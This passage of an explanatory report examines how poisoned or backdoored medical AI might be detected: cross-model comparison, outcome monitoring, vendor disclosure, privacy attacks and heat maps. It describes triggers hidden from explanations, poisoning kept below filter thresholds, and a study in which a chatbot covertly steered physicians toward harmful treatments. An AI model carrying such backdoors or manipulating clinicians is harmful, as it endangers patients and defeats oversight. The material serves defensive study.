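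NYU Langone describes the screen as nearly real-time, independent of the model it checks, and easy to run on consumer hardware. The hardware claim can apply only to the matching, because the main experiments used GPT-4 to extract the triplets, and GPT-4 runs on its developer's servers.

### What the graph cannot know

A new treatment has no triplet until someone updates the graph, so the screen would flag correct advice about it. The screen would also pass some dangerous advice, because the graph does not contain the patient's record. "Ibuprofen treats pain" is true and would pass, even if the patient has kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen dangerous. A triplet such as "warfarin, treats, blood clots" also leaves out the dose, so an answer could recommend ten times the right amount and pass.

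Omissions are invisible too. If a poisoned model simply stops mentioning a vaccine, it makes no false claim for the screen to check.

The graph can also be poisoned, because a program built it from PubMed's abstracts and articles. In the drug-ranking experiment described earlier, one false abstract was often enough to add a link to a similar graph. An attacker who plants the same false claim in the medical literature and on the web could corrupt both the model and the graph used to check it.

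Some systems allow simpler checks. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and teeth and 8 measurements. A program can reject anatomically impossible positions for these points. A poisoned model would pass this check if its errors stayed within the normal range, but the check would still limit how large those errors could be.

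### Comparing several models

Hospitals can also run several models on the same patient and compare their outputs, which doesn't require a list of facts. If an attacker has poisoned one of three X-ray models, that model should contradict the other two when the trigger appears, and the hospital doesn't have to know what the trigger is. This comparison works during clinical use, when a backdoor that earlier tests missed might become active.

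Abtahi and colleagues propose to detect poisoning this way with a system called MEDLEY, which shows clinicians the models' separate answers instead of combining them into one. The hospital would first record how often the models normally disagree, because even unpoisoned models disagree on difficult cases. It would then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about older women's scans. If one vendor's model disagreed with all the others, the hospital would suspect that vendor. If all the current models agreed with one another but differed from their older versions, a change in medical practice would be a more likely explanation than poisoning.

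The team calls the proposal "unvalidated" and has not assessed its cost or how many false alarms it would raise. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025), in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, had earlier run more than 30 language models on 12 invented cases, none of which involved poisoning. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%.

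Their results also give a reason to distrust agreement among models. In the case labelled sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 95% of the models agreed on congestive heart failure. In the case labelled Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, 90% agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder. Either the diagnoses are mislabelled in the published table or most of the models were wrong. When the models' most common diagnosis matched the label, agreement was between 48% and 75%.

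A system for checking AI that detects brain haemorrhages is closer to what a hospital could use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes five models with different designs that look for bleeding on the same scans as the main detector. A radiologist can use the number that agree with the detector to judge how much confidence to place in its result. The system is meant to catch ordinary errors, but a hospital that trained the five models on its own verified scans could also use them to check a vendor's product for poisoning.

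Agreement between two general-purpose models is also evidence that a diagnosis is correct, though far from proof. According to *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another.

### When models share their mistakes

Comparing the answers of several models won't expose poisoning if the models have learned the same falsehood. Developers train language models on many of the same web pages and articles, and several medical products may be built on one foundation model. A backdoor in that foundation model could produce the same wrong answer in all of them, so a hospital comparing them would see no disagreement.

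Different models make many of the same mistakes even without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they are accurate or share features. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

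A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so showing every answer would have preserved correct answers that the vote discarded. But someone would still have to work out which answer was right.

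Asking one model the same question several times gives even less protection. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had the same system answer each medical exam question eight times. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then tested the unanimous answers by having the system search for evidence against its own answer and respond again. It changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. They also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, on the theory that a model with no real knowledge will generate a different reason each time. When the system used both signals to decline doubtful questions, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and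 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

These were ordinary errors, and planted errors could be harder to detect. In the fever experiment described earlier, the poisoned samples contained false explanations as well as false answers. A model trained that way might give the same convincing reason eight times, and under this check that consistency would count as a sign of knowledge.

A hospital therefore needs to know where each model came from before it can interpret agreement between them. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small reference model to find poisoned training samples, and states that this defence works as long as the same attacker has not compromised both models. The best comparison for an X-ray model may be a simpler model that the hospital has trained on its own carefully labelled scans, even if it is less accurate.

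### Watching what happens to patients

Patients' later diagnoses can reveal errors that every earlier check missed. The hospital compares the model's results with biopsies, follow-up scans and final diagnoses, separately for each group of patients. This requires no access to the model and catches harm from any cause, but it takes time.

Suppose a cancer model normally misses 10% of cancers in one group and poisoning raises the rate to 15%. If the hospital sees 200 such cancers a year, it would expect 20 misses and find about 30. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation from year to year, is

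$$\sqrt{200\times 0.10\times 0.90}\approx 4.2,$$

so the increase would be large enough to notice. With only 50 such cancers a year, collecting the same evidence would take four years. A hospital that monitored 20 groups of 200 cancers each would also have a better than one in four chance of seeing 30 or more misses in at least one of them every year by luck alone, so it would have to investigate some false alarms.

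Missed cancers can't be counted until they come to light, which may take another year or more. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored system would typically run for 6 to 24 months before anyone noticed. A backdoor that someone triggers only a few times a year might never show up in the count.

The hospital can shorten the wait by having radiologists reread a random sample of the scans that the model marked as clear. It can also track the model's recommendations, which doesn't require any diagnoses. Yang and colleagues' poisoned GPT-4o recommended MRI scans more than twice as often as the clean version, and a hospital that counted these recommendations would notice the jump within days. However, it would need figures from before the poisoning for comparison, and it would have to rule out a harmless software update as the cause.

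Hospitals that use the same vendor's model could also pool their results. Four hospitals that each see 50 relevant cancers a year would collect as much evidence in one year as one of them would in four. Abtahi and colleagues note that tracing a fault to a vendor requires such coordination, and that health care has no arrangements for it yet.

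## Why is transparency said to be needed for safe deployment, and what does it cost?

A hospital that can judge a model only by its answers checks it slowly and may never find a backdoor. The vendor holds the training data, the label history and the full test results. Many researchers therefore want vendors to disclose more.

*Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health. Participants said that without transparency, AI "simply cannot be integrated into real-world decision-making". Taken literally, this is wrong, because hundreds of US hospitals adopted a proprietary sepsis model before outsiders had properly tested it. The claim that hospitals cannot adopt opaque models safely is more plausible, but it needs an argument.

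### The safety argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary accuracy tests miss some serious faults.
2. Outsiders can find those faults only if they know the training data, the intended use and the test results.
3. Hospitals and their patients bear the harm when a fault goes unnoticed.
4. Disclosure is therefore a condition of safe use.

The poisoning experiments support the first premise because a clean test set contains no triggers and an average score hides damage to a small group. Testing also misses ordinary faults when the developer's test patients differ from the hospital's.

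The third premise is also reasonable. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that official summaries of AI devices may leave hospitals to manage the uncertainty that remains after a device reaches the market. They have not tested this.

The second premise is too strong. A hospital can run a model on its own patients and compare the results with later diagnoses without knowing how it was built. Disclosure mainly helps the hospital choose which patient groups to test first. A hospital that has to monitor 20 groups will get false alarms by chance, as described earlier. If it knows that the training data contained almost no children, it can start by testing the model on children.

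Many hospitals also do little of their own testing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a survey in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI checked its accuracy and 56.9% checked it for bias. In another survey, only 44% checked for bias locally. The argument for transparency applies most strongly to hospitals that skip these checks, because they depend on what vendors and other hospitals publish.

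### What would each kind of disclosure reveal?

Disclosure is better at exposing ordinary faults than poisoning.

| What the vendor discloses | What it could reveal about ordinary error and bias | What it could reveal about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients are in the training data | Groups with too few patients | Very little, since poisoned data can have the same mix of patients |
| How people made and changed the labels | A poor definition of the disease, or unreliable labellers | One account or hospital making unusual changes |
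| Where the data and any pretrained model came from | Outdated or unsuitable sources | Which products share a corrupted source |
| Test results by hospital and patient group | Where the model performs badly | An attack on one group, if the test labels are sound, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent |
| The model's parameters | Little directly, though outsiders can run their own tests | Possibly a trigger, if researchers search for one |

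Disclosure helps against poisoning mostly after someone becomes suspicious, when investigators need to know who contributed which data and which hospitals use the resulting model. Before then, an honest vendor can disclose only the flaws it knows about, such as having few older women in its data. If 250 of its images were poisoned without its knowledge, it would truthfully report high accuracy on clean images and omit the backdoor, and a dishonest vendor could lie.

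### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example used to argue for transparency is a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Its problems came from how Epic designed and tested it, and nothing suggests that anyone poisoned its data.

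Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

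With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of those patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

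Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. His team also used clinical criteria.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the prediction reflects what the doctor already thinks. This can count as a success in a test on old records. An AUC does not reveal either problem, so a hospital would have learned more from the definition of sepsis and the list of inputs than from a more precise accuracy figure.

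### What later studies of Epic's models found

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The table compares Epic's AUC with the combined result for the five models that more than one study tested.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, combined |
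|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within the period used for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly matched in testing, so vendors' results are not always inflated. Some of the other gaps are partly due to differences in the patients studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, and the third, a much larger study of older adults, found an AUC of 0.82. In one study of the sepsis model, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so even an accurate average would have been a poor guide to how well the model worked for any one hospital's patients.

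Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits.

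Epic reported a range of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the outside results matched or exceeded Epic's range at nearly every site. The researchers say they got this range from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

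By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The case is evidence for the first and third premises of the safety argument but against the second. The Michigan researchers exposed the weakness using only the model's scores and their own patients' records. They needed access to the running system and to clinical data, as well as statistical skill and the freedom to publish.

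### How much do makers disclose now?

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered clinical trial. Twelve had posted trial results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for at least one subgroup of patients.

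These counts understate how much research exists. The team searched the medical literature for device and manufacturer names combined with outcome terms such as mortality, and found trials through links in the FDA's device summaries. This search could miss a study that measured only accuracy if no summary linked to a trial for it. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) identified 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products alone, some of which may not be on the US market. But a hospital looking to buy a device might start from the FDA's public record, and would have trouble finding such studies from there.

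The radiology studies often omit the information a hospital would need to check for bias or for an attack on one group. Most gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the size of a group and the product's performance in it. Those 77 studies covered 52 products.

Two other projects scored transparency on a scale from 0% to 100%. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), medical AI products with a peer-reviewed publication scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and those without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (2022), three tools whose developers took part in the assessment scored 67%, 67% and 59%. One of the main obstacles was the developers' limited information about datasets they had obtained from others. A vendor in that position could not trace a poisoned sample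 to its source.

Lui and Wang point out that the public summaries leave out much of what manufacturers give the FDA, partly because the law protects confidential information. An issue the summaries don't mention may therefore still have been examined.

### Model cards and dataset documentation

A model card is a short document in a standard format that describes a model's intended use, training data, performance and known limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, recording who collected it, from whom, how they labelled it and what is missing. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on health datasets, dataset makers should describe which groups the data include or leave out and any known biases. The recommendations also call for developers to check how their models perform in those groups.

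Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues found that researchers complete such documents only sporadically. They had no agreed standard, few tools to reduce the work and little reward for doing it. Workshop participants suggested a public registry of datasets and models, similar to the US registry of clinical trials. Hospitals could also consult such a registry after an attack to find out which products had used a corrupted dataset.

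Most model cards rely on the vendor's own claims. *SMART* (2026), a model card for clinical AI, lists the developer's claims beside the results of a separate evaluation. Its example card gives a claimed AUC of 0.78 and marks the evaluated results as pending. A similar card for Epic's first sepsis model would have shown a claimed AUC of 0.76–0.83 and, from 2021, an evaluated AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

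The workshop participants wanted a third party to do a similar check on where the data came from. This check would be more useful against poisoning than the rest of the card. A verifier could confirm that the files still match their hashes and that each listed hospital supplied them, but false data from a legitimate contributor would still pass.

### Does openness help attackers?

Workshop participants called the hacking of medical AI a substantial barrier to transparency and asked for research into how large the risk is. The risk depends on what the vendor publishes.

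Reading about a finished model's training data does not let an attacker change it. If the vendor retrains the model, however, the attacker can use that information to prepare poison suited to the next version. Even then, keeping the data secret offers limited protection. In the warfarin experiment described earlier, poison prepared on a substitute set of patients did about as much damage as poison prepared on the real set.

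Publishing a model's parameters helps an attacker more, because unlimited private testing makes it easier to design an evasion attack or check whether a planted backdoor works. Publishing a defence's settings is also risky, since an attacker who knows a filter's threshold can keep poisoned data just below it.

Security engineers often reply with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883: a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who rely on secrecy tend to overestimate their security, because designs leak and fewer people check secret ones for flaws.

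The principle only partly applies to medical AI. The owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key in minutes, but a model has no key, and the vendor would have to retrain it to change its weaknesses. The principle is therefore a clearer argument for publishing how a vendor built, tested and defended a model than for publishing its parameters. Some information does work like a key and should stay secret, such as the codes used to sign scans, the scans reserved for testing and the exact time when a developer will copy data from a public website.

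### Can disclosure expose patients?

A model can reveal whose records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's scan or record submits it to the model and checks the model's confidence, which tends to be slightly higher for cases in the training data.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk for individual patients in seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every record was in the training data of about half the models. They then compared the models' confidence in the correct label with and without that record:

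$$\text{AUC}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence when the record was in the training data, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the corresponding values when it was not. Confidence $p$ is expressed as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 (confidence of about 88% and 73%) and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is about 0.92, so an attacker would usually guess correctly. The team gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records.

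On average across all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was almost perfect for a few patients. Larger models exposed more of these patients. On a set of skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any image with the smallest network, but it did for about one in ten images with one of the larger networks.

Unusual patients were at greater risk. Patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the 1% most exposed emergency department records as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records, even though the models were trained only to assess breast density.

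These scores apply to a well-informed attacker. The researchers could compare 100 models trained with each record to 100 trained without it, which a real attacker would have to approximate. In a more realistic test against two public chest X-ray models, the attack reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 using one other public model for comparison. But the X-rays inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected which hospital an X-ray came from.

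Revealing that a patient's data helped train a model matters most when it also reveals a diagnosis. MCML (2026), a German research centre for machine learning, gives Knolle's hypothetical example in which an insurer learns that a former cancer patient's data helped train a tumour model and raises the patient's premium. A patient whose scan helped train a general X-ray model faces less risk.

This creates a conflict with dataset documentation. A datasheet stating that every patient in the training set had lung cancer is useful to a hospital, but it also lets an attacker who learns that someone was in the set infer that the person had lung cancer. Keeping the model's design secret would not prevent the attack, which needs only the model's predictions. A vendor can make the attack harder by limiting who may query the model or by returning a label without a confidence score.

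Knolle and colleagues recommend access controls, differential privacy or both. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible models, the training method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding one record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. In the experiments, stronger protection reduced the risk for all patients, but the risk for some patients with several records still exceeded the limit for a single record. The researchers therefore want the guarantee to cover all of a patient's records together.

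They expect well-protected models to lose little accuracy overall but call some trade-off between privacy and performance inevitable, especially for rare diseases. The noise that hides an unusual patient also makes it harder to learn from that patient. The noise also offers no useful guarantee against a few hundred poisoned samples, because the limit for 250 records is at least $e^{250\varepsilon}$.

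### Trade secrets and unread documents

Vendors also have commercial reasons to disclose little. In the 2022 pilot with three tools, business constraints were the other main obstacle to disclosure, though the evidence was anecdotal. A company may have paid for years of expert labelling and not want competitors to copy its methods. Its contracts may also forbid it from naming the hospitals that supplied the data.

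Much of the information a hospital needs would be of little use to a competitor. Epic could have disclosed that it defined sepsis by billing codes without revealing its model's coefficients. Lui and Wang suggest that manufacturers protect sensitive details by publishing totals and ranges, as long as doctors can still interpret the results safely. A manufacturer could report the number of older women in a dataset this way, but not the names of data suppliers, which an investigator would need to trace poisoned samples.

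Another worry is that nobody will use the documents. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* covers 1,227 FDA summaries, which average 11.3 pages. A hospital choosing one product has to read only one of them, so the content is probably a bigger problem than the length. Lui and Wang argue that a summary full of technical terms can look complete while leaving out who was never tested, who must monitor the device and how to challenge its results. They have not yet tested whether such summaries mislead readers.

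Standard formats would let a program compare products automatically. But a completed form can give false reassurance if a hospital accepts it in place of a local test.

### Graded access

Several of these conflicts become easier if different readers receive different amounts of detail. A workable division might look like this:

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| Public | Intended use, definition of the disease, broad make-up of the data, results by patient group, known failures |
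| Hospitals that use the model | Full test reports, list of inputs, history of versions, and a way to test the model locally and publish the results |
| Independent auditors and regulators | Training data, label logs, names of contributors, parameters and training code, all in a secure setting |

The FDA system works roughly like the top and bottom rows, since reviewers see material that the public does not. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* argues that this is not enough and calls for detailed disclosure to the public as well as regulators. The Epic case supports that view, because researchers at a customer's hospital published the evidence of poor performance. If only official auditors could examine models, patients would depend entirely on the auditors' skill and independence.

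Even an auditor with full access could miss poisoned data. In the earlier example, one hospital poisoned 250 of a million images from 50 hospitals. If the auditor had radiologists relabel 1,000 randomly chosen images, the sample would have only a 22% chance of containing at least one poisoned image.

Sampling each hospital separately would not reliably identify the dishonest one. Among 200 images from that hospital, two or three would be poisoned. If ordinary labelling errors affect 2% of images, it would show six or seven errors where the others average four, and about five honest hospitals would show seven or more by chance. The label log is a better starting point than a random sample because the auditor could use it to recheck every scan whose label someone had changed from "pneumonia" to "no finding", although this would miss scans that were falsely labelled from the start.

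## Do explanations of individual outputs help clinicians notice a faulty model?

Because audits can miss poisoned data, some researchers hope that doctors will catch faults while using a model. If a doctor could see why the model classified a scan as healthy, a strange reason might expose the fault. For this to work, the explanation has to reveal the fault, and the doctor has to notice it and overrule the model.

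### Added explanations and readable models

The calculations in an opaque model, or black box, are too complex for a person to follow, but developers can add an explanation afterwards. For a scan, this is usually a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the result. For a patient record, it may be a list of feature scores, which estimate how much each entry raised or lowered the predicted risk. Users of Epic's first sepsis model might have seen from such a list that their own antibiotic orders were raising the score. A language model can generate written reasons for its output, but the poisoned models that produced advice against vaccines also produced fluent reasons for it.

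The alternative to explaining a model's outputs is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short points score or a few if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only readable models give faithful explanations. A separate explanation only approximates the model, because if it matched exactly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

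Many of the AI devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market are black boxes. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that a rule requiring explanations would therefore, for now, mean adding explanations to black-box models.

### How a heat map could expose a trigger

Grad-CAM, a common way to draw heat maps, uses the grids of numbers that an image model computes internally. Each grid, called a feature map, records where a certain pattern appears in the scan. The heat at row $i$ and column $j$ is

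$$H_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at that position. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average rate at which the score for the chosen label rises as the values in map $k$ rise. Negative totals become zero, so the heat map shows only evidence in favour of the label.

Suppose a poisoned X-ray model has two feature maps, each a three-by-three grid. The first responds to cloudy lung tissue and has the value 4 in one cell over the lung. The second responds to a white square and has the value 3 in the lower left corner. All other values are 0. For the label "no finding", cloudy tissue has a weight of −0.5 and the square has a weight of 1. In the heatmap, the cloudy cell gets 4 × −0.5 = −2, which is set to 0, and the corner gets 3 × 1 = 3. The model labels the scan "no finding", and the only coloured region is the corner, which contains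 no lung.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tested this on a real model, using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They added a small black square to 40% of the training images. They counted an attack as successful if the model predicted the target disease with at least 90% confidence on an image with the square from a patient who did not have that disease. With a three-by-three-pixel square, the attack succeeded up to 99.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% in the clean control. The AUC on clean images was about 0.85 in both cases.

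In the published example X-ray, the heat map's highlighted area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the square was. A heat map from a middle layer of the network located the square more precisely, probably because earlier layers detect simple patterns such as dark pixels.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. It rests on one example image, which the researchers could compare with the same X-ray without the square. A hospital would not have that second image. The researchers did not ask radiologists to find the fault. They also acknowledge that they did not test a trigger placed in an area a doctor would expect the model to use. For example, if the false label were an enlarged heart, heat over the breastbone would seem reasonable because the heart lies behind it.

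### When the heat map looks normal

A trigger spread thinly over the whole image has no single location for a heat map to show. In the three-by-three example, the second feature map might have the value 1/3 in all nine cells, for the same total of 3. In the heat map, the cloudy cell still gets 0 and the other eight cells get 1/3 each. Software usually rescales a heat map to its brightest point, so the radiologist would see an even colour over most of the chest, as might also happen with a healthy scan. This fits the earlier finding by Feng and colleagues that a heat map did not reveal their frequency trigger.

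Heat maps also do little to reveal a backdoor when a hospital tests a model before deployment. The hospital's test scans don't contain the trigger, so their heat maps will look normal. A developer who still has the training data could use heat maps to look for the poisoned scans. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, the developer could calculate how much of each map's heat falls outside the lungs and inspect the scans with the most. The 100 scans with a white square would probably rank near the top, along with some unpoisoned scans that show a pacemaker or a position marker.

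An attacker who controls training can also tamper with the explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a "fully disguising" attack, in which the trigger changes the model's prediction but not the heat map. In a "red herring" attack, the heat map changes to draw attention away from the manipulation. Researchers tested both attacks on everyday pictures and traffic signs, not medical scans. Such attacks are more plausible from a dishonest supplier than from a technician who can only add images to an archive.

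Even an accurate heat map shows only where a model found evidence, not how it used that evidence. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. A radiologist who sees colour over the correct part of the lung may therefore conclude too quickly that the model has recognised the disease.

### The largest test with clinicians

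*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a heat map reveals a fault in a model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

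The first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Participants were randomly assigned to see these predictions with heat maps (226) or without them (231). The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour said the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions.

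Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who had heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from heat maps. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

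MDedge reports that most of the damage from the biased predictions came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. A poisoned model that classifies sick patients as healthy would cause the opposite error, and the trial provides less evidence about that. The trial was also a web survey, and its participants were younger than average and not imaging specialists. A radiologist might be quicker to question a pneumonia model that highlighted the spine.

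The trial made the fault easier to spot than a backdoor would be. Half of the AI predictions came from biased models, while a backdoor might affect one scan in several thousand. By the time an affected scan appeared, the radiologist would have seen many sensible heat maps from the same system and would have good reason to trust it.

Heat maps may not improve clinicians' accuracy much even when the model is sound. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for clarity and trust, so clinicians can apparently like an explanation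 that does little for their accuracy.

### When the explanation does the persuading

A chatbot can defend a wrong answer when a doctor questions it. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from a chatbot.

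Each physician used the same model under two secret sets of instructions. In the adversarial condition, the instructions were to steer the physician towards options that an expert panel considered harmful, and in the aligned condition, towards the correct ones.

Over 2,485 decisions, physicians chose correctly 83% of the time with the aligned chatbot and chose the harmful option 2% of the time. With the adversarial chatbot, those figures were 25% and 49%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial chatbot, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering, and clinical experience gave no clear protection.

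The 47-point gap overstates how much the adversarial chatbot impaired physicians' own judgment, because the study compared it with a chatbot that steered them towards the right answer, not with physicians working alone. The researchers also made the chatbot harmful through instructions rather than poisoned training data. A model that had learned one false claim about a drug would be unlikely to steer physicians towards a different harmful target in each case. The result is closer to what a malicious supplier, or someone who could rewrite a chatbot's instructions, might achieve.

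Ordinary-looking errors can mislead doctors too, even after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians offered suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions.

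Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians resisted it better than medical students did. The researchers suggest that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as further evidence. Experience helped less against the adversarial chatbot, possibly because the chatbot could respond to each physician over several turns.

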